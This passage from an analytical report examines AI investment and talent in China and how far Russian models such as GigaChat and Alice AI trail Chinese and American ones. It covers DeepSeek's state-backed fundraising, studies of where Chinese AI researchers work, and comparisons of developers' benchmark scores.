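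Local governments offer help that developers can use immediately, such as computing vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Shanghai's vouchers could rent about 4,800 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a year, at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour. This is valuable for a start-up but small compared with a leading developer's needs. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that run on Chinese chips, according to press reports from November 2025. The discount mostly offsets those chips' higher power use.

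### $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure "likely understates" spending because government guidance funds do not appear in databases of private deals, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

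China's guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* concludes from this that total funding in the two countries is much closer than the private figures suggest. But the $184 billion covers 24 years, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's 2025 figure would raise it to about $20 billion and reduce the American lead from 23 times to 14 times. Even if the funds had spent all of the money in the last ten of those years, the United States would still have invested nine times as much.

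The comparison also omits what companies pay for themselves. DeepSeek took no outside money before 2026, so one of China's best developers added nothing to the $12.4 billion. The omission of large technology groups matters more, and it favours China, because American groups spend far more from their own profits:

- Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year.
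- ByteDance planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, according to press reports.
- Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024.
- Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion.

By these figures, two American companies were spending about seven times as much as the three Chinese ones combined. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and both sides have probably revised their plans since.

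DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, nearly twice what all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors in 2025.

### Duplication, price cuts and losses

Chinese cities often duplicate each other's AI investments because each wants its own industry. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The five cities that hold shares in Z.ai are a mild case, since they backed the same company. More often, each local government supports its own developers and data centres, and weak companies survive longer than they would on private money alone. This is wasteful, but it makes the industry more resilient by sustaining the large field of developers that Gul describes as China's strength.

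Crowded markets also push prices down. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, Baidu made two of its models free, and other companies followed. Z.ai told shareholders in 2026 that customers were moving from a "blind price war" to paying for quality. It had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February and its charges to software developers by 83% since the end of 2025. Demand exceeded its supply of computing power at the time, so scarcity may explain the increases as well as quality does. DeepSeek instead made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, which left output tokens about 35 times cheaper than GPT-5.5's, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

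In 2025 Z.ai kept 41% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, and spent 4.4 times its revenue on research and development. Its revenue grew by 132% and its research spending by 45%. In a simple projection where its gross margin and both growth rates hold, gross profit would not cover research spending until about the end of 2030, even before counting marketing and administration. Revenue would by then be around 48 billion yuan, nearly half of the 101 billion yuan that one forecast gives for the entire Chinese market for large language models that year. Z.ai would have to dominate its home market, sell a great deal abroad or spend less on research. Higher prices could bring the date forward, and 2026 began well for the company on pricing.

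Public investors share the risk of these losses, but so far they have made large paper gains on Z.ai. Funds that bought shares in 2025, when the company was worth somewhat more than 20 billion yuan, held stakes worth many times as much by July 2026.

### Did DeepSeek need the state?

DeepSeek is a counterexample to the idea that state support built China's successful AI companies. It refused outside capital for years and relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (the figure is in Singapore dollars). It released V3 and R1 during that period, and Liang still owned nearly 90% of the company in early 2026. Z.ai had backing from several city governments, but in April 2026 its best model and DeepSeek's were within the margin of error of each other on Epoch AI's index.

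DeepSeek benefited from things the state pays for, such as universities, a strong power grid and public research. Government institutions produce about a quarter of China's AI papers, according to CIW. But hundreds of other Chinese companies had access to the same resources and did not build R1. State investment was therefore not necessary for a Chinese company to come within months of the frontier, at least in 2024, at that year's costs.

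Those costs have since risen, and in the spring of 2026 DeepSeek began looking for investors to pay for more computing power and better staff benefits. It raised more than $7.4 billion in June, including about $3 billion from Liang himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal article. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which had at one point planned to lead the round, contributed about $150 million, or 2%. Earlier reports had suggested a larger state role. In May Fortune (2026) named the chip fund as lead investor, and The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described the company as turning from a self-funded outlier into a "state-backed national champion".

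DeepSeek's second round, in the autumn, brought in much more public money. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, and state-owned investors provided more than a fifth of the money, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, which drew on company records and Chinese press coverage. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each took 7.65% of the round, or about 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Telecom, whose regional branch buys from Z.ai, also invested.

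State investors have also bought into Moonshot AI. By May 2026 its new shareholders included the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a Shanghai state fund and a state-owned telecoms group, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Cheng called the investments a strategic national move towards technological self-sufficiency. In both companies the state invested after the models had proved successful, which is safer than investing early, but this means its investment does less to explain how the companies succeeded.

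State shareholders may offer DeepSeek more than cash. Mint suggests that the company hopes to secure more Chinese-made computing power, which is in short supply. A company with powerful public owners is likely to get priority, though there is no public evidence that DeepSeek has.

Liang has kept control of DeepSeek throughout. Most outside investors put their money into a partnership that he manages, have no vote and, in the first round, had to hold their stakes for five years. The national AI fund, the exception, bought shares directly and kept its voting rights. But it invested only $150 million in a company then worth over $50 billion, which gives it about 0.3% of the votes at most, so it cannot outvote Liang. Beijing has more influence over DeepSeek through its other powers. It regulates the company, decides which foreign chips may enter the country and can stop the company's researchers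 from travelling abroad.

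## DeepSeek's staff and Chinese researchers abroad: where the talent goes

China trains more AI specialists than the United States, but many of its best have gone to work for American companies and universities. Two studies dominate the debate over whether this is changing. Two Stanford researchers looked at who works at DeepSeek, and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed up on 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019.

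### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, had profiles for 211 of them and institutional affiliations for 201. Zegart and Johnston used these records to trace where each person had studied or worked.

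Of the 201 people, 111 had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one. Thirty-one of those 49 spent one year in the United States, and nine spent five years or more. By 2025, 15 of the 201 listed a current American affiliation. Zegart and Johnston concluded that American universities were "steppingstones" for people who then took their skills back to China.

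They published an update through the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The percentages exclude 85 authors without known affiliations, a much larger group than in 2025. In the first study, those without known affiliations had published very little and were probably early in their careers. If none of the 85 has ever studied or worked abroad, the share with purely Chinese careers is 65%.

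### Errors in the affiliation data

OpenAlex sometimes merges people with similar names into one record. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, complained on the OpenAlex user forum that the catalogue had combined a biomedical researcher with someone who wrote a paper on metal alloys. Chinese names are especially prone to this error because many different names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

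Several of Zegart and Johnston's results look like errors of this kind. Their list of American institutions where DeepSeek's authors had supposedly studied or worked includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, the organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. They name Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as examples of researchers who moved to the United States and stayed, but both are credited on all five DeepSeek papers.

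Zegart and Johnston call the people who appear on every paper the Key Team, which has 31 members in both studies. Anyone on all seven papers in the 2026 update must also be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people as in 2025. Yet 14 of them had purely Chinese careers in the first study and only ten did in the update. Changes in the database are a likelier explanation than four of them taking posts abroad within 14 months.

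Merged records mostly add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the share of DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 54%, and the share with American experience is probably lower than 30%. These errors may also explain why authors with American ties appear to be the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations, since a merged record includes the other person's citations.

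A smaller count by hand supports this. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched for the online biographies of 31 DeepSeek researchers (a different group from the Key Team), including the core contributors to its papers and people listed as having left. He found educational histories for 22. Only two had foreign degrees, one from Monash University in Australia and one from the University of Texas at Austin, and another had been a visiting student at Stanford. Allen had expected their professors to have trained in the West, but eight of the 13 academic advisers he traced had only Chinese degrees. The sample is small, and Allen counted degrees, so he would have missed most short research stays.

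### What happened to the 100 who were in America

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is a follow-up to a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, a research organisation in Chicago. The institute's researchers drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference, and recorded the careers of their 675 authors. Exactly 100 of these had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution in 2019. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the same 100 people on LinkedIn and personal websites.

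Of the 100 researchers in the sample, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Given the sample size, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. This agrees with CSET's older finding that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates up to 2018 stayed in the United States for at least five years.

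Sheehan and Zhuang classified employers by where they are headquartered, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working for an American institution. Some of the 87 may live in China, though Sheehan and Zhuang do not report how many. All 100 had already built careers in the United States by 2019, and younger researchers, who arrived later and under harsher visa policies, may behave differently.

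### Why the two studies agree

Zegart and Johnston studied people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so almost anyone in their sample who had once lived in the United States must have left. Their finding that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China therefore does not show how many Chinese researchers in America go home. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers are working in the United States, 870 stay and 100 return to China. If DeepSeek hires 20 of the 100, a study of its staff will show a 100% return rate among its American-trained researchers, although 87% of the whole group stayed.

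The Carnegie study has the opposite blind spot. It can measure how well the United States keeps the researchers it already has, but it leaves out people who never went. That group has grown quickly, as a comparison of NeurIPS authors shows. Sheehan and Zhuang give the 2019 figures and those from a repeat of the study in 2022:

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | Nearly half |
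| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% |

In 2019, 37% of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China and 56% in the United States. The 2022 study did not include the same breakdown. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution had a Chinese first degree, as in 2019, well over half of the Chinese-educated authors were working in China by 2022. The long-term change is larger. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, had earlier estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese authors accepted at NeurIPS over a decade were working abroad, 85% of them in the United States.

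Conference papers are an imperfect measure of talent, because Chinese academics need them for promotion and many of the best researchers in America work for companies that publish little. But China is also producing more leading research by other measures. It had 41 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to CIW.

The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it attracted, but it attracts a smaller share of each new generation. American developers still depend heavily on those who came. Qian estimates that Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

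### Yao Shunyu, Yang Zhilin and the ten who left

News coverage of Chinese researchers going home focuses on a few famous people. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

Such cases are poor evidence of a general movement, because a researcher who stays at Google doesn't make the news. Yang is one of the 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and 87 of the others stayed with American institutions. But this count can understate the returnees' value to China. The ten who went to Chinese institutions include Yang, another start-up founder, two people with leading roles at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. Kimi K3, from Yang's company Moonshot, ranked third in the world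 at its launch, so a single returnee can matter a great deal to a country's best model.

### Graduates, headcounts and pay

According to Fortune, China trains one and a half to two times as many people with AI-relevant doctorates as the United States. Chinese developers also hire people earlier in their careers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared vacancies at six Chinese developers with those at leading American ones. The American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and the Chinese ones for 1.6. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering vacancies were for students and new graduates, and part of the difference comes from counting these as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

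Chinese teams are smaller than American ones. Qian says DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, but the available figures suggest it was probably nearer a tenth. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At a steady growth rate it would have had about 2,500 at the end of 2025, and a twentieth of that is 125. SemiAnalysis had already estimated DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025, and 197 people signed the V3 paper. A twentieth is more believable for the autumn of 2026, when it would have been 265 people.

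Total headcount also exaggerates the difference in research staff. Anthropic employs many people to sell and support its products, while only one of the 47 vacancies that Wu and colleagues found at DeepSeek was in sales.

Pay is harder to compare. Qian estimates that Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Fortune puts the average salary of a Chinese AI engineer at 402,000 yuan (about $57,000) a year. Eight times that is roughly $460,000, which is plausible for an American lab if it excludes most of the value of employees' shares. Shares can be worth far more than salaries. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that the company had 4,747 employees that month, so the options came to about $20 million per employee. No Chinese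 start-up could match that, although the average is misleading because former staff hold some of the options and early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

Top AI researchers in China can earn high pay. ByteDance hired Guo Daya, the first-named author of DeepSeek's R1 paper, for a package that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. That is about 250 times Fortune's average. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported the package, citing unnamed sources, and Bloomberg relayed the report (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). ByteDance also gave its AI staff special stock options to keep them, and a Chinese robotics company advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor. DeepSeek may lose more of its best people to other Chinese companies than to American ones.

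### American barriers to coming

The United States has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and less pleasant to stay. From 2018, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, its government delayed visa renewals and discussed banning Chinese students. Prosecutors charged some Chinese researchers, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the government. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). Simon argues that openness to foreigners is America's main advantage in training and keeping scientists, and that restrictions aimed at China erode it.

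In 2020 the US government also restricted entry for students from universities with ties to the Chinese military. Five of the 18 first degrees Allen lists for his sample of DeepSeek staff are from three of these universities. The rule may have kept some of these graduates in China, though others may have graduated before it took effect or never meant to leave.

In September 2025 President Trump set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, initially for one year. The government later exempted most people already in the country on another visa, so an employer could usually still hire a Chinese student from an American university without paying the fee. The fee is small for a company that pays researchers millions, but a serious obstacle for a university hiring a young scientist from abroad.

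Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. The Next Web reports that 80% of that decline came in the last year, which would mean a fall of about 87% in that year. Stanford may instead have meant that the number itself fell by 80% in the last year, in which case the earlier decline was steeper. The latest year may look worse than it was, because databases can be slow to record recent moves. The figure covers researchers of all nationalities and counts only new arrivals, so it could fall this far even if most Chinese researchers already in the United States stayed.

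### Chinese recruitment and limits on travel

China has long paid scientists abroad to return. The Thousand Talents Plan, launched in 2008, offered them money and posts, and American officials came to see it as a way of taking technology. On 1 October 2025 China also opened the K visa to young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a Chinese employer's sponsorship. Chinese citizens need no visa to return, so the K visa does little to bring back people like Yang.

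The government is also making it harder to leave:

- In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning them from going.
- By May 2026 some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, whatever their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.
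- On 15 September 2026 the government brought in exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, adds that the authorities can use them against engineers and company founders.
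- Later that month, officials told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA.

Part of the background was a dispute over Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation.

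These rules keep people in China but could make those abroad reluctant to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that journeys home might now be "one way". The rules also give young engineers who want international careers a reason to leave before officials consider their work important. No published data yet show whether either effect is large.

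### Talent compared with compute

Chinese researchers are one reason the gap between the two countries' models isn't wider. Their employers have between a seventh and a sixteenth of America's compute, and the researchers have found ways to do more with it. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers had relied on designs that use only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, and Z.ai then adopted its method. Moonshot developed its own design for long texts. Distillation also helped, but a team without strong engineers could not have built K3 or V4 Pro with copied answers and inferior chips.

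American developers can adopt the methods that Chinese researchers publish, so this ingenuity rarely puts a Chinese company ahead for long. Epoch AI points out that to overtake the leaders, Chinese researchers would need ideas that help companies with few chips much more than companies with many. Otherwise, they would have to keep their ideas secret.

Talent explains less of the remaining lag than compute does. The Chinese developers whose flagship models slipped in late 2026 were short of chips and access to American models, and nobody has blamed a lack of engineers. The chip shortage also makes recruitment harder, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. ByteDance's large offer to Guo shows that top researchers are scarce too, but 100 more researchers would help DeepSeek less if they had to share the same chips.

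Qian similarly argues that even a real brain drain from the United States would be too slow to affect the frontier during a deliberate slowdown. A doctorate takes around five years, so students who decided in 2025 not to go to America would mostly start their research careers around 2030. If the fall in arrivals lasts, American developers will at that point have fewer Chinese-trained researchers to replace the generation that stayed.

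## GigaChat and Alice AI: how far behind Russian models are

Russian developers have far less compute than Chinese ones, and most of them save it by building on Chinese models.

| Developer | Model | Parameters (active for any one token) | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, November 2025 | 702 billion (36 billion) | Random |
| Sber | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, 2026 | 432 billion (28 billion) | Random |
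| Yandex | Alice AI LLM, October 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Yandex | Alice AI Foundation, September 2026 | 80 billion (3 billion) | Random |
| T-Bank | T-Pro 2.0 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| MTS | Cotype | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B |

T-Bank is an online bank and MTS is a mobile operator. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, traced the origins of their models through tests, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

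Sber has since replaced GigaChat 3.5 Ultra with GigaChat 4, which it launched on 26 November 2026, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Alice AI is the assistant in Yandex's apps. On 2 December Yandex gave all Alice AI users access to an agent that browses websites, phones businesses and collects offers, but leaves the user to confirm any purchase, according to ПРАЙМ's *"Яндекс" открыл доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту для всех пользователей Алисы AI* (2026).

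### Starting from another model's weights

A model trained from scratch begins with random weights, and pretraining has to teach it everything from spelling to programming. A developer can skip most of this work by loading the published weights of an existing model and continuing to train them on its own data. The new model usually keeps the old one's architecture and much of its knowledge, along with its gaps.

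*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by Yandex's Alice AI Team, reports that Yandex built its 2025 model by starting from Qwen3-235B and pretraining it further on several trillion tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. Yandex has said that a full training cycle took about a tenth as long as it would have from random weights, according to bne IntelliNews. Gref's complaint in July 2026 that Yandex had merely retrained Qwen was therefore right about where the model came from, but "merely" understates the amount of further training.

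Yandex trained Alice AI Foundation, released in September, from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens, then on another 570 billion to lengthen the texts it can handle and improve its reasoning. The whole project took about six months. Training from scratch was feasible because the model is small. If compute is proportional to tokens multiplied by active parameters, the main run needed about a tenth of the compute of DeepSeek's V3 and a thirtieth of V4 Pro's. By the same estimate, retraining Qwen3-235B on three trillion tokens would have needed slightly more compute than training the new model.

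Yandex uses the new model, which is not yet a finished assistant, to test designs for a future reasoning model that will run Alice AI's agent functions, according to the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы.

T-Bank still builds on Qwen. On 1 December 2026 its parent company released five small models that choose between options the user supplies and give the probability that the choice is right. A bank can use them to route customers' requests. According to Kommersant, a Moscow business daily, the largest scored 74.3 out of 100 on the company's own Russian-language benchmark, compared with 64.3 for the Qwen3.8 model it is built on. The developers admit that they chose the tasks themselves and that other tasks could have changed the ranking.

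### Why GigaChat counts as Russian

Sber describes GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B) as "inspired by DeepSeek V3", a Chinese model, but trained from scratch on Sber's own data. The model uses three of V3's main techniques: activating only part of the model for each token, compressing the record it keeps of earlier tokens, and predicting several tokens at once. Its size is also within 5% of V3's.

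DeepSeek published these techniques for anyone to use. Z.ai also adopted DeepSeek's attention method, and nobody calls GLM a DeepSeek model. Reusing weights makes a company more dependent, because weights hold what a model has learned, and learning it takes most of the chips and data. A company that can train a large model from random weights could keep developing models if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, but one that starts from Qwen would have to stay with the last version it downloaded. Russia's 2026 law similarly reserves the label "sovereign" for models that a Russian company built entirely by itself.

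GigaChat has since moved away from V3. For version 3.5, Sber replaced some attention layers with a more efficient type, which cuts the memory needed for each token to about a quarter, according to the model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. Sber calls the combination of layers its own design, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the same efficient type. Yandex similarly built Alice AI Foundation with an attention design from Moonshot's Kimi and a way of balancing work inside the model from DeepSeek.

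### What Sber's and Yandex's scores show

Sber compared GigaChat 3.5 Ultra with DeepSeek's V3.2, a model from late 2025, on 15 measures. GigaChat was ahead on seven and averaged 60.1 to DeepSeek's 61.0. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | Russian-language tasks | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| RubQ | Factual questions in Russian | 76.1 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
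| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Computer tasks by typed command | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |

GigaChat does better in Russian and worse in mathematics, academic knowledge and work with computers. Its software repair score rose from 8.6 to 42.6, but many of the best models now solve more than 70% of these tasks. Part of the gap is because GigaChat 3.5 Ultra answers without a long chain of reasoning.

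Until late November 2026, Sber's best model was, by Sber's own figures, roughly level with a DeepSeek model about a year old. GigaChat 4 shortened that lag. In Sber's tests it shared first place on general tasks with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which was two months old, and led in Russian dialogue with 86 points to 82 for Qwen 3.5, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*. Sber also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, but the rivals ITWeb lists include no American model and not the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For agent work, GigaChat's weak point, ITWeb reports a 15-point improvement but no rival's score. Developers' own tests tend to overrate their models, as DeepSeek's did with V4 Pro.

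The Alice AI Team published a similar comparison for Yandex's new model. On HardMultiQA, the team's own test of factual questions in Russian, the model scored 67.9% and the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash 65.4%. But on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge in English, Yandex's model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek 89.4%. Some of the highest scores in the team's report also use a generous rule, such as the 88.7% for olympiad mathematics, which counts a problem as solved if any one of eight attempts is right.

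Sber's and Yandex's MMLU-Pro scores are roughly comparable, because both companies tested the unfinished base version of V4 Flash and got nearly the same result, 65.9% and 66.5%. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's base version scored 74.5%, while Yandex's model scored 66.8% with one-ninth as many active parameters.

### From six months to five years

Published estimates of Russia's lag differ by a factor of ten.

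| Who | Date | Behind China | Behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher School of Economics' AI centre | December 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Herman Gref, Sber | September 2026 | About 6 months | About 12 months |
| Anton Frolov, Sber | October 2026 | About 6 months | About 12 months |
| Maxim Oreshkin, presidential administration | October 2026 | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
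| Maksut Shadayev, digital development minister | November 2026 | 6 to 8 months behind the "leading" models, country not named | – |

Gref said Russian models trail Chinese ones by half a year and, according to Kommersant, that Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount, which puts Russian models 12 months behind American ones. He also told a Sber conference that he feared the Russian lag would persist. Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI division, gave both the six-month and 12-month figures to the state news service Vesti and called the lag "not fatal".

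Shadayev's estimate, reported by ПРАЙМ, is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Epoch AI puts the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier. If Shadayev was comparing Russian models with American ones, he was in effect placing them level with Chinese models, which even Sber does not claim.

The Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, gives the outlying estimate, a lag of three to five years. Sokolov relays it in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* without explaining how the university's centre arrived at it. The estimate cannot be right for the best models Russians could use. In December 2025, such a lag would have put them level with models from between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. But Yandex's October 2025 model was built on weights that Alibaba had published that same year.

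The estimate makes more sense as a judgement on Russia's whole AI industry, and the centre wrote of Russia's lag in developing generative AI. A country can have good models by using ones that others give away, yet still be years from producing everything it needs to build its own. Sokolov cites another broad measure, Tortoise Media's 2024 index of implementation, innovation and investment, which ranks Russia 31st of 83 countries. The estimate also came before Sber and Yandex released much better models during 2026.

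The shorter estimates come from people with an interest in making the gap look small. Sber sells GigaChat, and Oreshkin gave his figure to participants in a Russia–Africa media forum while promoting Russian models to partner countries, according to ПРАЙМ. But Russian developers can also gain from warning about the gap, since they want more chips and public support. Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, warned in September that Russia could fall "catastrophically" behind, according to The Moscow Times.

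Sber's own scores are consistent with GigaChat trailing DeepSeek by about a year before GigaChat 4 and by several months after it. The lag in agent work is probably longer. Adding China's lag behind the United States puts the best Russian models at least a year behind the American frontier.

### Outside tests and rankings

Few outsiders have tested Russian models. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat could not solve some fairly basic tasks, according to bne IntelliNews, which doesn't specify which tasks or how many. The newspaper published its findings before GigaChat 4 came out. Strong models also make elementary mistakes, so a few failures are weak evidence of a model's general level.

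A year earlier, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in *Import AI 417* that GigaChat's open models were significantly worse than Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. He also doubted Sber's scores for its closed models, which Sber said solved 87% of the problems in a programming test where an open one solved 38%. Outsiders could not check the closed models, but Sber has since published the weights of its flagships, so anyone with enough chips can now rerun its tests.

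CAISI and UK AISI gave no scores for a Russian model when they assessed V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. GigaChat is also missing from an international ranking of AI apps by monthly users, which the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compiled from August 2026 data. Yandex came 13th, just ahead of DeepSeek, and was the only Russian company on the list, according to Ведомости's *Алиса AI вошла в топ-15 самых популярных ИИ-приложений в мире* (2026). The ranking measures popularity, not ability, and it counts users of Yandex apps that include Alice AI, some of whom may use those apps for other purposes.

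### What Russian models know about Russia

Russian models do best on questions about Russia. In November 2026 researchers at ITMO University in St Petersburg published a study that covered 16 Russian models and 12 benchmarks and included 14 industry interviews. One benchmark, SLAVA, has 14,000 questions about Russian history, geography, society and sociology. Russian models took its first six places in early 2026, whereas the top three in November 2024 had included American and Chinese models, according to CNews. The ITMO researchers attribute the change partly to a larger share of Russian data in training.

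SLAVA mainly tests local knowledge and doesn't show how well a model handles programming, mathematics or research, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Specialists from Yandex, Sber and T-Bank also took part in the study. Still, Yandex's results follow the same pattern, strong on Russian facts and weak on English ones. Many Russian models of early 2026 started from Qwen, so some of the six winners probably did too. Retraining a Chinese model on Russian text may therefore be enough to win on SLAVA.

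The ITMO researchers advise against training on Russian text alone. They estimate that the Russian-language internet is 10 to 20 times smaller than the world's, and recommend that Russian make up 5 to 30% of a model's training data.

### Who uses them

GigaChat had almost 20 million monthly users in November 2025, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier, according to Sber's figures in Газета.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025). Russian businesses, however, are turning to Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's models processed 54% of the tokens on its own cloud platform, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex built at least some of its models on Qwen, so models of Chinese origin handled between about 35% and 89% of the tokens. On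 MTS's cloud, customers used 11 times as much Chinese AI in those six months as in all of 2025. Chinese models are cheap for their quality and easy for Russians to pay for, whereas sanctions keep many Western companies away.

According to Rusbase, a Russian technology site, Forbes examined the digital plans of 55 Russian government agencies for 2026 to 2028 and found that 40 had not yet chosen an AI model. Qwen was the most popular foreign model among the other 15. The transport inspectorate plans to use Qwen to process letters from the public but is considering switching to a small GigaChat model. The justice ministry has chosen GigaChat to check standard documents.

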